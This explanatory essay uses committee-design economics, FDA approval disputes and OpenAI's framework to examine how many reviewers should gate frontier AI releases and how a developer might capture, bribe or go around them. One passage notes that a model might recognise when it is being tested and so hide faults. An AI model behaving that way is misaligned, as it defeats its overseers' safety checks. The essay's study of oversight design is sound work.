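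In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction during a cybersecurity review. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a temporary step on the "path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The limited release let officials restrict a model without keeping it from everyone, unlike the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier.

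How much this reduces the risk depends on whether harm grows with the number of users. If a single customer could cause the whole loss, the trial in the example would be no safer than a general release. Choosing trustworthy customers makes that less likely, but it also makes the trial less informative. If a thousand approved customers each used a model 300 times and none of them tried to misuse it, those 300,000 uses would provide very little evidence about what happens when someone does.

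## When do several reviewers do better than one?

Akkar's case for a single decider assumes that all the reviewers ask the same question, see the same evidence from the developer and vote as they think best. Real reviewers may specialise in different dangers, make mistakes of their own, or come under pressure from the developer. A committee might want approval from more than one reviewer for any of these reasons.

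### Reviewers who judge different risks

In Akkar's theorem, a model is either safe or unsafe for everyone. But a model that is no use to a hacker might still help a terrorist make a virus. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses four kinds of risk separately: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Few people are experts on more than one of these.

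Suppose one reviewer judges the risk of cyberattacks and another judges the risk of biological weapons. Of every 100 models, 60 have an acceptable cyber risk and 60 have an acceptable biological risk. The two risks are unrelated, so 36 models are acceptable on both. Neither reviewer can run tests, and each needs to be 80% sure that the risk she judges is acceptable before she approves a model. If the cyber reviewer decides alone, the developer has no reason to supply evidence about biological risk. The reviewer approves 75 models, and 30 of them carry an unacceptable biological risk.

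| Who must approve | Models approved | Approved with at least one unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber reviewer alone | 75 | 39 |
| Both reviewers, using one test that covers both risks | 60 | 24 |
| Both reviewers, each using a test of her own risk only | 56 | 20 |
| One reviewer who must be 80% sure that both risks are acceptable | 45 | 9 |

All 36 fully acceptable models are approved in every case. Giving the second specialist a veto nearly halves the number of bad releases, but a single reviewer responsible for both risks allows even fewer. If two specialists are each 80% sure that their own risk is acceptable, and the tests are independent, there is only a 64% chance that both risks are acceptable. To match a single reviewer who is 80% sure about both risks together, each specialist would need to be about 89% sure. If four specialists covered four unrelated risks and each were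 95% sure, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one risk was unacceptable.

So different risks are a stronger argument against a decider who cares about only one of them than against having a single decider at all. Akkar's theorem still applies if every reviewer calls a model "safe" only when all its risks are acceptable. But it is hard to find one person who can judge them all. A generalist who has to learn virology before she can check the developer's biology report needs a lot of effort to test it, which lowers her approval threshold. A virologist can check the same report with less effort, so the developer has to show her more evidence.

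A committee could instead appoint the most demanding reviewer in each field as the decider for that risk, with the power to veto a release on that ground alone. Akkar's reasoning would then apply within each field, at least if evidence about one risk were of little use in judging the others. No decider could leave her testing to a colleague, because no colleague would cover her subject. The thresholds would have to be higher than a single decider's, for the reason just given.

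This arrangement needs good tests for every risk, and some risks don't have them. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. A decider for manipulation would therefore have very little evidence on which to base a veto. She might block everything or approve everything, and in either case the developer wouldn't learn what to improve.

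### When one risk is a clue to another

The risks of a model are probably related. A model that deceives its overseers may also be more likely to misuse its hacking skills, so a good test result for one risk is mildly reassuring about the other. Bardhi and Guo allow for this by giving each voter her own good or bad state and letting the states be correlated. Their earlier result, that the persuader has to satisfy only the strictest voter, holds only if the states are perfectly correlated. Otherwise he may have to satisfy several voters.

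How much the voters then learn depends on what each test may cover. If a test can draw on everyone's states, the strictest voters end up indifferent, as described earlier. If each voter's test covers only her own state, the strictest voters may learn their states fully, while the most lenient approve whatever they hear and any in between get partial information.

In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three voters each need to be about 97.5% sure that a project is good for them before they approve it, though their exact thresholds differ slightly. The project is good for all three 24% of the time, bad for all three 72% of the time, and mixed otherwise. The persuader does best by telling the strictest voter truthfully whether the project is good for her. He tells each of the other two to approve whenever the project is good for them, but when it is bad for them, he still tells one to approve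 61% of the time and the other 64% of the time. They follow his advice because the strictest voter's approval makes them much more optimistic. The project passes about 25% of the time, and never when it is bad for the strictest voter.

If the strictest voter had decided alone, the persuader would have stopped at her threshold. In the committee, he gives her certainty because her approval helps him persuade the other two. Bardhi and Guo call a voter in her position an "information guard". This is an advantage of a committee over a dictatorship, since the other voters' vetoes lead the persuader to give her better evidence about her risk than her own veto would. The advantage requires at least three voters and moderate correlation, and everyone must know how all the tests work. If each voter could see only the design of her own test, the persuader would gain by weakening the strictest voter's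 test slightly, and she would no longer get full disclosure.

In Bardhi and Guo's model, the strictest voter never does worse when each report covers one subject than when a single report covers them all, and the persuader never does worse with the single report. A committee of specialists might still ask for the comprehensive report because they expect more information to help them. Requiring a separate experiment for each voter doesn't constrain the persuader if every experiment can still draw on all the risks.

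In the example with two specialists, a comprehensive test lets the developer pick out models with exactly one unacceptable risk, which only one reviewer would object to, and get 24 of them approved. With separate tests, the developer can't choose as precisely and gets 20 bad models approved. But about two of those 20 have both risks, and none of the 24 do. If the risks make each other worse, as deceptiveness and hacking skill might, the committee may still prefer the comprehensive test.

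### Reviewers who make independent mistakes

The second argument for requiring several signatures is that reviewers make mistakes. In Akkar's model, reviewers interpret every result correctly, so a second opinion on the same evidence adds nothing. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz assumed the opposite and compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", where any one of several people can approve it.

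Suppose each of three reviewers approves 20% of unsafe models and blocks 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three approve an unsafe model with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and a safe model with probability 0.9³, or 73%.

| Rule | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 3% |
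| Any one of the three can approve | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three lets through fewer unsafe models than relying on one reviewer, and it also blocks fewer safe ones. Requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only for people who mind unsafe releases enough. If half of all models are safe, those are people with a break-even belief above about 0.72, meaning they would have to be more than about 72% sure a model is safe before releasing it. That surely includes anyone worried about a catastrophe.

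These gains come from having three independent judgments, and a committee can often collect those while leaving the decision to one person. She could ask three teams to test the model separately, read all their results, and approve it only if all three found it safe. She would then make the same decisions as three reviewers with vetoes. This wouldn't help if the mistakes were her own, such as misreading statistics or trusting a persuasive executive. Only someone else with the power to stop her could correct those.

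It is also doubtful that reviewers' mistakes are independent when they all rely on the developer's evidence. Suppose 10% of unsafe models have a fault that the developer's tests cannot detect, so every reviewer who reads the report approves them. Each reviewer makes her own mistakes on the rest, and still approves 20% of unsafe models overall. The chance that an unsafe model gets past all three is now

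0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

The committee then approves about 10% of unsafe models, roughly 13 times as many as when all the mistakes were independent. If the reviewers' mistakes about safe models are still independent, the committee blocks 27% of safe models, as many as three fully independent reviewers would, but gets only about half of their reduction in unsafe approvals. More reviewers would not help much. Ten would block 65% of safe models and still approve 10% of unsafe ones.

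Tests might miss a fault because the model recognises when it is being tested, or because nobody thought to test for that danger. Three reviewers who design different tests are less likely to all miss the same fault than three who read the same report. An extra reviewer is therefore worth most when she gathers her own evidence. If she only reads what the developer provides, she can catch a bad inference in the report but not a bad measurement.

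### Reviewers who can be bought

A single decision-maker is also an obvious target, because a developer that wins her over with a future job, or by threatening her career, has no one else to persuade. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, argue that committees may exist partly to make this kind of influence too difficult, even when the extra members add no new information.

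In the model, every expert knows exactly what a project is worth to society. The applicant doesn't, but he can secretly promise each expert a bribe that he pays only if the project passes. Suppose a release's value to society is equally likely to be anything from a $10 million loss to a $10 million gain, and the developer earns $20 million if it is approved. The reviewer values a dollar for herself as much as a dollar for society.

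If the reviewer decides alone, the developer's best bribe is $5 million. She then approves any release that costs society less than $5 million, so half of all harmful releases get through. The chance of approval rises from 50% to 75%, and the developer's expected profit after the bribe rises from $10 million to $11.25 million. If a second reviewer also has a veto, the developer has to pay both of them to get the same effect, so no bribe is worth its cost and both reviewers vote honestly.

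The number of vetoes required grows with the developer's stake. If approval were worth $200 million to the developer and nothing else changed, it would take 20 equally corruptible reviewers to make bribery pointless. Fewer are enough if reviewers differ widely in how corruptible they are, because the developer doesn't know who is hardest to bribe and has to offer everyone enough to persuade that reviewer. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's example of such differences, the number rises only with the square root of the stake, and five reviewers would be enough.

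Every member needs a veto for this to work. As Name-Correa and Yildirim note, Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 that an outsider can capture a committee for nothing if votes are public and approval needs less than unanimity. The outsider promises each member a large reward if she votes yes and her vote is decisive. If all three members of a committee accept, the vote is 3–0, no single vote was decisive, and the outsider owes nothing.

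Threats are even more useful to the applicant than bribes, because he never has to carry them out if the project passes. Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that where threats are possible, a committee should be larger or better protected from outsiders. They also find that it helps to keep the members' names secret, or to make anyone who votes yes write a laborious justification, because that member will then want a larger bribe. Secrecy would be hard to arrange for frontier AI, because few people are qualified to review a model and most of them know one another.

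The model is compatible with Akkar's advice. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that when investigating takes effort, only one member becomes informed and the rest approve whatever she approves. The others are still worth having because the applicant would have to bribe them too. A gate could let its most demanding reviewer make the judgment and give a few others a veto they would rarely use. This doesn't reduce accuracy if she is the only one who can test. If the others can test too, she may start relying on their work, as in the earlier example of unanimity.

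Adding veto holders protects only against capture by a developer that wants approval. A competitor trying to stop a rival's release would need to capture just one reviewer, and a willing one would be easier to find among more veto holders.

Splitting up regulators' tasks and means of monitoring is another defence, because it can reduce their freedom to make private deals with the company they supervise (Laffont and Martimort, 1999, *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*). The intuition is that a regulator who sees only part of the company's affairs can't tell how much her silence is worth to it, so she has to settle for less. The result depends on regulators making only offers that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

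Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two separate regulators instead of one reduced both the efficiency of the outcome and the extra profit that the company made from its private information. A safety committee might accept the lower efficiency because it wants the developer to gain less from private information. But regulators who each see only part of the evidence may also miss a danger that shows up only when the parts are put together.

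### What happened when one official could overrule the reviewers

A developer or a government may find it easier to replace a reviewer than to bribe her. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so he can remove a demanding member by waiting for her term to end. The dispute Constantin described over OpenAI's preparedness team shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company's internal reviewers are still in place.

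US drug approval provides better-documented examples. FDA staff examine each application, but the director of the responsible centre can overrule them, so the director is close to a single decider, with the staff as advisers.

In June 2023 Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, for children aged four and five. The agency's reviewers had opposed approval because they thought the evidence of benefit was too weak. A larger trial then missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again and extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

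In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after the treatment. In July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first and then agreed, and a week later the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA restricted the approved use to patients who could walk and added its most serious kind of warning.

Marks appears to have been lenient, and we needn't suppose that Sarepta had captured him. He thought that families facing a fatal disease with few treatments should be able to take the chance. In the theorem's terms, the FDA gave the decision to someone with a lower threshold for approval than his staff, which is the opposite of what Akkar recommends. A staff veto would have kept Elevidys off the market in 2023, but a majority vote might not have, because the FDA's outside advisers had supported approval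 eight to six. The later deaths don't prove that the staff were right about the drug's benefits, which were the main point in dispute.

The Trump administration forced Marks out in March 2025 after a conflict over vaccines, before the FDA restricted Elevidys. In May it replaced him with Vinay Prasad, who had criticised the Elevidys approvals. Prasad resigned in late July under political attack, partly over Elevidys, and returned to the job less than two weeks later.

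Prasad was stricter than his staff about vaccines. In May 2025 reviewers wanted broader approval for two Covid vaccines, but he overruled them and limited the vaccines to older people and those with a medical condition that put them at higher risk. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, reportedly because Prasad had again overruled his staff. The agency reversed the decision about a week later, after Moderna changed its application and promised a further study in older adults.

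The flu vaccine episode gives Akkar some support, since a demanding official got a company to promise more evidence. It also shows how a strict decider can cause problems when companies don't know her standard in advance. Moderna had already finished its main trial when the FDA objected to the trial's comparison vaccine.

These cases support the argument that a gate controlled by one reviewer is unstable. The same centre's standard changed sharply when one person left, and political pressure helped to decide who held the job. But a committee may be no safer from a government willing to replace all of its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should get vaccines. Requiring several reviewers to approve a release protects against a developer that can influence one or two of them, but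 it offers less protection against whoever appoints them all.

### Can a developer go around a strict gate?

All of this assumes that a model that fails the gate stays unreleased. A strict gate may achieve much less if the same danger can reach the public another way.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* provides for one such possibility. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarised the clause when OpenAI introduced it that April, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

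The clause still seems to be in force, although it may not survive the planned rewrite of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the rewrite in August, does not mention the clause. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of the framework two weeks later, when it classified Astra as Critical.

Even without the clause, a competitor's release can influence OpenAI's decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI tells it to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

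This reasoning is partly right. Suppose a reviewer values a safe release at 0.25 and an unsafe one at −1, so her break-even belief is 0.8. If a rival's unsafe model is already available, another one might add only 40% as much harm. Her break-even belief then falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62. If half of all models are safe and she can't test for herself, the developer can now get her to approve 62.5% of unsafe models, up from 25%.

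But the rival's model also makes OpenAI's less useful, because customers already have something similar. If the benefit of a safe release falls to 40% as well, her break-even belief goes back to 0.8. A company that counts only the reduction in harm will lower its standard too far. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits how far they can fall, but the least careful developer with a comparable model sets that limit.

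OpenAI will also sometimes slow down on its own. In the August announcement, it said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

The US government's voluntary review may leave a larger gap. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and focus on the most advanced products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their sources were three unnamed people familiar with the policy, which the White House had not published.

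It is odd to exempt open models, because the government can't recall them, which makes their release the hardest to undo. If open models reach a given level of danger some months after closed ones, a strict gate for closed models delays the danger by only those months. After that, a user whom OpenAI would refuse can download an open model and use it with no company watching. Still, Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American ones, so reviewers with limited time might reasonably start with the most capable.

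A developer can also release its model in another country. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European hospital's computers. For dangers that cross borders, several national gates work like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which any one reviewer can approve. If three jurisdictions decide independently and each approves 20% of unsafe models, about 49% will be available somewhere. If one of the three approved no unsafe models, the figure would still be 36%.

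A large jurisdiction has some power to prevent this. A developer gives up a lot of revenue if it stays out of the American or European market, so it may prefer to meet the stricter standard everywhere. The threat of losing market access works best on companies that sell access to their models, and poorly on developers that give their models away or whose main market is at home.

### How the number of reviewers affects a developer's effort

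Committee size may also change how hard developers work on safety before they reach the gate. *Committee Size and Incentives in Political Selection* (Rivas, 2026) studies two candidates who each spend money to win a majority vote. Each committee member judges independently and is more likely to support a candidate the more she spends relative to her rival.

An extra dollar helps a candidate only if it changes a pivotal vote, and such votes are rarer on large committees, which weakens the incentive to spend. But a larger committee is also more likely to choose the candidate who spent more, which strengthens it. Rivas finds that if the candidates are equally matched, the second effect is always stronger, and total spending rises with the size of the committee until it reaches a ceiling. If they are unequal, spending peaks at some intermediate size. In one example, where a candidate's costs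 of investing are 14% of her rival's, a committee of three produces about 19% more spending than a single member, and more than any larger committee. If her costs are 20% of his, spending is highest with five members.

Reviewers at a deployment gate can approve both of two rival models or neither, so the gate is not a contest of this kind. Rivas's reasoning about decisive votes still applies to a single developer. Suppose more safety work would raise the developer's chance of satisfying each of three independent reviewers by one percentage point. The table shows how much its chance of approval would rise.

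| Chance of satisfying each reviewer | One reviewer decides | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

Under majority rule, a developer that is already likely to satisfy each reviewer gains little from further work, because one objection wouldn't stop the release. Under unanimity it gains a lot, because any single objection would. A developer with a weaker model gains more from further work under majority rule than under unanimity. Vetoes may therefore make careful developers more careful, and lead careless ones to give up or look for a way around the gate.

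The extra effort may not go into safety. The candidates in Rivas's model can spend their money on campaigning and visibility as well as on anything useful to the voters. A developer facing three reviewers could likewise fix its AI model or hire better people to write the safety report. It has more reason to fix the AI model if the reviewers can test it themselves.
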